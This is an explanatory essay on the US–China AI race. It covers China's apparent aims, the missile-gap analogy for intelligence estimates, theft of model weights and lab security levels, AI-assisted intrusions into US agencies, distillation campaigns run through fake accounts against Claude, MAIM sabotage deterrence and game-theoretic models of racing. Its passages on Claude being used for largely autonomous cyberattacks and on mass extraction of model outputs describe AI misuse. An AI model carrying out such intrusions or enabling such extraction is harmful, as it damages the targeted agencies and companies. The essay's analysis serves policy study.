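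Beijing's chip policy also suggests that it isn't racing to build superintelligence within a few years. A government that expected superintelligence that soon, and thought the first to build it would dominate, would probably tell its laboratories to buy every H200 they could get. Beijing preferred to protect Huawei. It might still want superintelligence eventually and expect the contest to last long enough for domestic chips to matter.

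Some Chinese companies' stated goals support the other reading, that China is also racing for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is general AI. Parts of the state have also shown interest in general AI. The Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Beijing also has a state-backed institute devoted to general AI.

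Talk of superintelligence helps companies in both countries to recruit and raise money, so it is weak evidence that they are racing to build it. Some Chinese researchers are less confident in private industry's prospects. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes one who praised his colleagues' efficiency but saw a lack of "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". Companies that publish their model weights also seem unlikely to be pursuing a monopoly. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wants the most advanced capabilities to be open to as many people as possible.

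American intelligence agreed in a 2025 assessment, quoted by Just Security, that China had a national strategy, but described its aim as becoming the "world's most influential AI power by 2030." Influence can come from selling cheap, useful models worldwide. The public evidence is consistent with a government that prioritises wide use of AI while allowing, and sometimes helping, companies to pursue more ambitious goals. That evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and Beijing could change its priorities quickly if a Chinese company came close to superintelligence.

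### "If we slow down, China wins"

*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

The argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed, which is unlikely because much of that speed comes from following the Americans. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, copy methods that already work and buy training data after the price has dropped. If these advantages are worth about six months, and American companies held back each new model for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about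 as much as they gained. The six-month figure is weakly supported, because IFP based it on scarce evidence and 80,000 Hours relies on the same estimate rather than confirming it independently.

China would also have to overtake the United States, and how soon it could do so depends on the kind of American slowdown. By IFP's figures, American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power. A complete halt to development for a year would probably erase the lead. A permanent American halt could not preserve it either, because Chinese developers can improve without American help, though more slowly.

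Qian doubts that China's engineers, electricity or data would matter much during a limited slowdown, although people who expect China to speed up often point to them. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Chinese laboratories train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet data as American ones.

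Another assumption is that China is trying to win the race to superintelligence. The evidence for this is good for some Chinese companies but weak for the central government. If the two countries are instead competing to use AI widely, slowing the development of new models would set America back less, because its businesses and armed forces could keep adopting existing ones.

Finally, "wins" implies that whoever gets ahead stays ahead. American companies have stayed ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, though no single model has kept the top place for long. But their lead has averaged only seven months, and it hasn't stopped Chinese developers from following. If AI automates AI research, even a lead that small might become decisive. This possibility is the most serious part of the argument and the hardest to test, because nobody can measure the effect before it happens.

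Some people who make the argument don't act as if they believe it. Selling China better chips is a strange policy if every month counts, yet Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was at the White House. The argument may still be right, but this suggests that "winning" sometimes means gaining market share.

On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States could slow down more comfortably once it was further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear threshold, a seven-month lead is too small to allow a slowdown, and a fourteen-month lead might be too.

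## What do espionage and sabotage do to the race?

A president deciding whether the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down relies partly on secret estimates of China's progress, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had almost none.

### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, so US agencies tried to estimate how many such missiles the Soviets would soon have.

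| When | Who | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence agencies jointly | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies jointly | 100 possible in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 | Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist citing secret intelligence | 1,500 by 1963 |
| January 1960 | Allen Dulles, the CIA's director | 50 already in service |
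| January 1960 | Air Force officers | More than 800 by 1963 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies jointly | No more than 25 |

The actual number was four, counting prototypes.

Secrecy helped the error persist. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found hardly any missiles. President Eisenhower wouldn't say so in public, because the flights broke international law and he wanted to protect them. The Soviets had protested against the first flight, so the secrecy mainly misled Americans. People who wanted more missiles leaked the frightening figures, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and continued to do so after officials briefed him in July 1960.

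The U-2 photographs couldn't settle the argument inside the government either, because they covered only part of the country. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the areas the planes had missed. The first American spy satellites, called Corona, could photograph much more of the country. Soviet launchers were large and easy to spot, but Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, found none when he went through the pictures in early 1961. He told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. In 1967 President Johnson admitted, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

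### Could the same thing happen with Chinese AI?

The August 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could produce, but politicians treated it as a forecast of what Soviet industry would produce. Analysts could overestimate Chinese AI in the same way if they assumed that Beijing would devote all of China's engineers and power stations to superintelligence. The highest missile figures came from the Air Force, which stood to receive the money for America's own missiles. Today the agencies that estimate China's progress also want better models and bigger budgets, and Clayton leads both the intelligence community and the president's AI group.

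Secret estimates exaggerated Soviet strength during the missile gap, but at other times they understated it. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets tested an atomic bomb, the CIA thought their first test would most likely come in 1953. In the 1970s American analysts were too slow to recognise how accurate Soviet missiles were becoming. An analyst who remembered only the missile gap might dismiss a real Chinese breakthrough.

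Other agencies can challenge an estimate from the inside. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau formally dissented from the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, though that didn't prevent the war. The intelligence committees can also question the analysts. Section 603 of the Senate's intelligence bill would write the community's analytic standards into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Those standards already require analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives, but a future director could weaken a directive more easily than a law. Section 604 would make some outside criticism harder by stopping the DNI's office from using its management budget to support analytic work by non-profits that take money from a foreign government, though a minority of governments would be exempt.

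The analogy with missiles fails partly because anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, while outsiders couldn't test a Soviet missile. A president who claimed that China had drawn level would have to explain why public tests put it months behind. But those tests cover only released models, so they couldn't disprove a claim about a secret one.

Satellite photographs ended the false alarm over the missile gap, but on their own they are unlikely to end one about AI. A satellite can count missile launchers and find a large data centre, but the data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a frontier model or serving videos. Spies inside the rival's projects might be able to end a false alarm, so good espionage can calm a race as well as feed it.

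### What theft does to a lead

Suppose an American company trains a model seven months ahead of anything in China, and a Chinese agency copies the weights a week later. China now has the same model, and most of the American lead in capability is gone. China still has fewer chips, so it can run fewer copies and will struggle to train the successor as quickly.

Stolen training methods help the thief more slowly but may do more lasting damage. The thief has to use its own computing power to train with them, but can apply them to every later model. The company may also never notice the loss, because an engineer can memorize a good idea and take it elsewhere.

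If a rival will soon steal whatever the leader builds, the leader gains less by rushing to build it. This applies most to a government that wants a long military lead. It applies much less to a company that wants customers, since a Chinese spy agency with a secret copy of Claude doesn't take any of Anthropic's sales. But a government that expects theft might hurry to use a new model while it still has the only copy.

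Theft can also make the follower less frightened. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China would have little need to attack American AI projects if it expected to keep up by copying them. This hardly justifies weak security, since criminals and other governments could steal from the projects too.

### How well do the laboratories protect their weights?

On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of the five security levels that RAND, a think tank, published in 2024. Each level describes the most capable attackers that a company could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

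| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the world's leading hacking agencies |
| 5 | The most capable agencies' top-priority operations |

The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. RAND could therefore have missed some defences, since Anthropic deliberately says little about them. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the leaked ratings, because Anthropic had itself conceded in August that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and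 Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic also said it didn't think any leading developer had reached the necessary standard.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees near the weights. These measures slow research. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* quotes her as saying that they have a real economic cost and make a company less competitive.

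Security measures slow down the company that adopts them, while the whole country bears much of the damage from a theft. Companies will therefore usually spend too little on security. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official, wants the government to require them to do more, and she is probably right. If a rule slowed all the American laboratories equally, they would at least not fear losing ground to each other.

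### The suspected breaches of US agencies

The same day, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used AI to break into US government systems. American officials told the newspaper the hackers had used Artex, a tool that automates much of an intrusion (The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). A Chinese engineer had released the tool that summer, originally for defence (Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*).

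The CIA system, at least, was less sensitive than one might expect. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* describes it as an unclassified system for analysing open sources, and an American official said no classified information was involved. The other suspected targets were the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use, and the Agriculture Department. Investigators had not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

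The link to China is also uncertain. When the FBI warned about Artex on 13 November, it said that some intruders who used the tool gained privileged access in under three hours, but it didn't mention the government breaches or blame China for them. Researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, so many groups could be using it. Microsoft has tied the tool to a China-aligned group, though not to these breaches. Trump shrugged off the reports, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us." The Chinese embassy denied involvement and accused its critics of using cybersecurity to smear China.

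An earlier case offers better evidence about how the attackers used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and agencies, with little human help. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could see the requests because they passed through its servers, but it could not have monitored an open tool running on somebody else's machines.

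None of these reports describes the theft of a frontier model's weights, but they do suggest where one might happen. When the NSA tests an unreleased model or runs a copy on its own network, foreign spies gain another place to look for it. Even if they obtained only the results of a classified test, they would learn which American systems are weak.

### Distillation

A company whose weights stay safe can still lose some of its lead to distillation. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic said it identified the three labs from IP addresses and other traffic patterns, and that they had focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

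The US government then made the same accusation. In April Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused groups, most of them Chinese, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI models, and promised to share information about them with American companies (Eadicicco (2026), *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese firms of model distillation in a joint advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic separately said it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February.

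China called the accusations unfounded and said that the whole industry uses distillation (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The claim about the industry is true, since developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but it doesn't answer the charge. The Americans object to fake accounts, stolen payment cards and the copying of a competitor's product without permission.

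It is much harder to say how much the campaigns achieved. The number of exchanges shows how hard somebody tried to copy Claude, but not how much their own model improved. Anthropic called the gains "meaningful" but couldn't measure them precisely, and it has a commercial interest in restrictions on cheaper rivals. The advisory might rest on better evidence than the public has seen.

Distillation also requires getting answers from the model, which stealing the weights does not. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September targeted models it had already made generally available. A company can therefore protect its newest model from distillation by keeping it private for a while, but that doesn't stop a spy who can reach the weights.

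### Help from the counterintelligence agencies

AI companies can't easily defend themselves against attackers whose methods only the intelligence agencies know. Rosen argues that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help. Section 701 of the Senate bill would set up a three-year pilot at the NSA's AI Security Center to share such intelligence with frontier developers. Section 606 would put a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department.

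Some threats also require law enforcement. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and government work. According to Asianet Newsable, Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to supplant American leadership, but didn't say that a foreign state was behind it.

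Closer ties with the agencies would reduce the privacy of people outside the companies. To find a distillation campaign, a developer has to examine its customers' traffic, and most customers aren't spies. If it passes those records to the NSA or the FBI, the agencies may receive information about Americans that they would otherwise have needed legal authority to demand. Under the pilot, agencies should share warnings freely with developers, but developers should share customer data with agencies sparingly.

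A crackdown on espionage could harm employees too. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The department ended it after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics complained that it treated people of Chinese origin as suspects. American AI depends heavily on Chinese-born researchers. If a new campaign drove a few dozen of the best ones back to China, China could gain more knowledge from them than the campaign kept from it.

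The companies would also hear about China from agencies that buy their models and help decide which models count as covered. A developer that receives a frightening secret briefing can't ask an outside expert to check it, but may well repeat the warning when it lobbies against rules that would slow it down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states prevent a race by using their ability to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

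The researchers argue that a country that alone had superintelligence, in their sense, might be able to overpower every other country, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Its rivals would fear this and couldn't rely on a promise that it wouldn't happen. They would watch its projects closely and disable any bid for dominance before it succeeded. Because each side would know that the other was watching and able to act, neither would make the bid.

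MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts against a rival that has only been building AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

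Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. To estimate how likely the prediction is to hold, he considers China threatening an American project and multiplies three rough guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

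0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The result is sensitive to the guesses. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent. The calculation is most useful as a reminder that the threat works only if all three things happen.

### Would the threat work?

To stop a rival's bid for superintelligence, a state has to notice it in time. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the danger point is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. David Abecassis, a critic, thinks this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs.

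False alarms are a bigger worry. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries that risk, with or without their proposal. They are partly right, but a policy of planning and threatening sabotage would make it easier for a nervous government to act. Under MAIM, an estimate as bad as the one that led Americans to demand more missiles in 1958 could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

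Red lines are also much less clear for AI than in nuclear deterrence. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while AI improves a little at a time. A company could hand research over to its models task by task, with no obvious day when people stopped doing it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threat. The two also argue that a limited early response would show a rival where the line was.

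That works if the rival reads the signal correctly. A blackout at a data centre might be a warning, an accident or the start of something larger, and staff would have to decide which while their systems were down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses a related scheme, an international ban on frontier development that its members would uphold by force if necessary. It notes that such a ban assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and that comes early enough for stopping to matter. A treaty could at least specify that level in writing.

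A determined state could also spread its computing across many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's biggest projects are concentrated and hard to hide, and that protecting them would take a lot of time and money. They also think rivals would see heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent.

This brings MAIM into conflict with the effort to prevent theft, because the defences that keep spies away from the weights also keep saboteurs out. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might not want American laboratories to reach level 5. No American government is likely to leave its best models exposed so that China feels secure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if both countries protect their projects well, the only remaining threat might be a missile strike, which would be far more dangerous than covert sabotage.

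Rehman and his colleagues raise a simpler problem. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, it may as well carry on, since it might escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay for protection and would face growing pressure at each step. This makes carrying on less attractive, but only by threatening something worse than the loss of the project, and that threat carries a greater risk of war.

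MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them calm. Its proponents are right that sabotage would tempt governments even without the theory. MAIM's most useful proposals, such as regular talks about red lines and ways to inspect each other's data centres, don't require either side to threaten an attack, though Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept inspections without that threat.

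### Who would give the order?

American law requires the president to sign a written "finding" that a covert operation is necessary. Congress would also be notified, though normally only afterwards if Cyber Command carried out the sabotage as a military operation. Neither kind of operation requires a judge's approval or a vote in Congress. Only Congress can declare war, but presidents have often ordered air strikes without asking it.

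In China the order would come from the party leadership under Xi, who also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. No independent body there could question the evidence beforehand or judge the decision later.

The evidence used to justify an American operation would come largely from the agencies that might carry it out. The CIA's analysts and covert operators answer to the same director, and the NSA's director also commands the military's hackers. Before the president signs a finding, analysts outside the operation should test the claim that China is close, and the committees should receive any dissent along with the finding. This review would take days. The government would have that time if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how fast a recursion would move, but if Abecassis is right, officials would have to choose between checking the estimate and acting in time.

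A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, so if the United States adopted MAIM, it would have to tell Beijing roughly what would provoke an attack. Congress could then openly debate that policy, including how sure a president must be before ordering an attack, without revealing how the United States would carry it out.

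## When does each side gain by racing, and when by stopping?

A government might race to superintelligence because it wants the benefits of winning, or only because it expects its rival to race. A government that races only out of fear might stop if its rival did, but one that wants to win would treat the rival's pause as an opportunity.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how two states that are both content with the status quo can still end up in an arms race. No world government protects them, so each arms itself. Steps that make one state safer often make the other less safe, which is called the security dilemma. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbours, but the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. When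 Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as directed against Britain.

Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that any country that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. An American official who is sure his country's AI programme is defensive could misread a Chinese response in the same way. Mistaking an aggressive state for a defensive one can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about causing a needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

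*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* argues that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The same hacking model serves for both attack and defence, so Beijing can't easily tell which the NSA intends.

Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built. The claim that "if we slow down, China wins" similarly leaves out the case in which both countries slow down.

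### One example, four games

Suppose the United States and China must each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or pause. For each state, winning safely is worth 10, losing to the rival −5, a catastrophe that ruins both −100, and a joint pause 0. If both race, each wins half the time and the chance of catastrophe is p. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability q. A state's average payoffs are then:

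- **Both race:** 2.5(1 − p) − 100p
- **It races alone:** 10(1 − q) − 100q
- **It pauses alone:** −5(1 − q) − 100q

The 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5. The table gives results for four levels of risk. In the first three rows, a second racer adds no danger, so p and q are equal.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | Both race | Race alone | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.5 | 8.9 | −6.0 | Deadlock |
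| 5% | 0 | −2.6 | 4.5 | −9.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 0 | −12.9 | −6.5 | −19.3 | Assurance game |
| 5% with one racer, 15% with two | 0 | −12.9 | 4.5 | −9.8 | Chicken |

Below about 2.4 per cent (2.5 ÷ 102.5), both states prefer racing to a joint pause. They would race even if they trusted each other completely, so diplomats would have no pause to negotiate.

When the risk is between 2.4 and 9.1 per cent (10 ÷ 110), the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both paused. At a 5 per cent risk, for example, a state that expects its rival to pause can gain 4.5 by racing, and a state that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too. A promise to pause is therefore worth little unless breaking it brings a penalty.

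If the risk is above 9.1 per cent, even a certain lead isn't worth it, and a joint pause is the best outcome for both sides. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who thinks another will leave to chase a rabbit may as well chase one himself. Similarly, a state does better by racing if it expects its rival to race, but it has no reason to cheat if it trusts the rival to stop.

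If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state should pause if it is at least 87 per cent confident that its rival will too. It needs only about 50 per cent confidence if the risk is 15 per cent, and about 33 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent.

The last row of the table assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one, perhaps because each cuts corners to beat the other. Each state would most like to race while the other pauses, but if the other is certain to race, pausing (−9.8) is better than racing too (−12.9). This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. As Jervis points out, a player tries to convince its rival that it will never back down. A government might therefore exaggerate its determination to race, which is disastrous if both do it and neither yields.

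### The same race, different beliefs

The United States and China could agree on every fact about their AI programmes and still have different incentives, because each side's incentives depend on how dangerous it thinks the race is and how much it fears losing. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 5 per cent and Beijing puts it at 15, and each thinks the risk is the same whether one state races or both. Beijing would join a pause it could trust, but Washington would race whatever Beijing did, so Beijing would race too. Inspectors and hotlines wouldn't help much. For a pause to work, Washington would have to change its mind about the risk or face a large enough penalty for racing.

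The choice also depends on how bad it would be to lose. If losing were worth −20 instead of −5, the game of chicken in the table would become a prisoner's dilemma, because giving way would be worse than a joint race. In the assurance game at 15 per cent, a loss worth −50 would raise how confident a state must be that its rival will also stop from about 50 to 80 per cent. Anything that makes losing look worse, including talk of permanent domination by the winner, makes it harder to stop.

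The exact percentages depend on the values in the example. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post with nearly the same payoffs, notes that the point at which trust becomes enough depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1 per cent risk is enough. A commenter objected that a leader who expected superintelligence to save him from ageing might value winning far more than the post assumes.

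Intelligence agencies mostly try to estimate how capable a rival's AI is. Chinese leaders' beliefs about the danger would matter at least as much, because those beliefs determine whether the leaders would keep to a pause.

### How a race wears away safety

In the example, states either race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) instead studies teams of developers that all race but choose how careful to be. Luck determines each team's ability, and the team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

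In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the "enmity" between them, which ranges from none, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to full, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning but also raises the chance that its victory ends in disaster, so each team weighs one against the other. The model is solved for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own while the others kept theirs.

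Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity always raises the danger, more teams usually raise it, and more knowledge can raise it. The table shows the results of their formulas when ability varies over a range twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
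|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has a fair chance of winning, so it has something to lose by being careless, while a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When every team can see the others' abilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

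Intelligence agencies exist to supply this kind of knowledge. In the model, an accurate report that the rival is close behind makes the leader less careful, and a false one, like those that led to belief in a missile gap, would do the same. A report that the rival is far behind makes the leader more careful, but on average the information still increases the danger. However, when enmity is low and cutting corners on safety helps a great deal, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' abilities than for each to know only its own, though neither is ever safer than no team knowing any team's ability, including its own.

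This is a weak reason to withhold information from presidents. The teams in the model can't respond to each other over time or agree to stop. At full enmity, they also consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, whereas most governments would surely rather lose a technology race than be destroyed.

### When later models make stopping possible

In several newer models, the loss from a catastrophe can outweigh the gain from winning, which can make mutual restraint stable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development of general AI. Accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first but exposes both countries to a shared loss. If that loss is smaller than what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is larger,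 mutual restraint is stable, but so is a joint race.

Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 per cent. Its expected gain is 12, so a shared loss above 12 makes cooperation possible. This model gives the loser a better outcome than most models do, because it assumes that the country that finishes second also benefits from the new technology.

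*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can start ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. For two equally matched states that see a rival's victory as a total loss, and with the least uncertainty about the race, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is about nine times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each state is less sure that racing would bring victory.

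The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. These surveys are reasonable evidence of how worried experts are, but poor evidence of what Trump or Xi believes. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These points don't make the algebra wrong, but they are reasons for caution about the claim that a moratorium is getting closer.

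### Secrecy and falling behind

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models rivals that can respond to each other, suggests that secrecy can be dangerous too. In the model, two companies can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the best AI model is ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

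In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, they can slow to the pace of safety research without any government forcing them to, and in between, either pattern can be stable. Suppose advancing together at full speed would raise each company's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half that speed. Slowing to match it would reduce each company's profit growth by about five percentage points a year. By the model's formulas, slowing is worthwhile for both companies once racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 5 per cent a year.

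Restraint is harder if the companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

A spy inside a Chinese laboratory could make a race more reckless or a pause more stable, depending on whether the governments want to stop. If neither will stop, learning that a rival is close encourages corner-cutting, but if both would hold back as long as the other did, each needs to see what the other is doing.

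*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them one step per round, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player who had gone further won a prize but risked a setback. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option, which suggests that pushing China further behind could make Chinese developers less careful. However, only winners risked a setback, so the players faced no shared catastrophe, and a government has more at stake than a prize in a laboratory game.

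### What the games leave out

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Applied to AI, they leave out at least five things that affect whether the US and China could stop racing.

States are not single actors. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party also competes at home, with a presidential election every four years. A boom before the election may matter more to it than a catastrophe afterward. Leaders also can't bind their successors, as Jervis stresses, so Beijing would have to judge whether the next president would keep Trump's promise. China's leadership changes less often, but Washington can see much less of how it makes decisions.

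Companies race too, and an American developer may fear another American developer more than a Chinese one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a developer to race: impatience, danger that falls partly on others, and the rewards of beating a rival. Only the last would shrink if the rivals merged or stopped competing. Congress can pass a law that binds every American company, while no one has that power over countries.

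The countries also make their choices repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. Each can make a small concession, see whether the other matches it, and return to racing if it doesn't. In the many-round version of the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain cooperation if, in the meantime, both countries do better by showing restraint than by racing. But general AI arrives only once. As its arrival becomes more likely in each round, future punishment counts for less, so the countries would find it easier to agree early than at the last moment. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that build up along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, could instead create conditions for cooperation.

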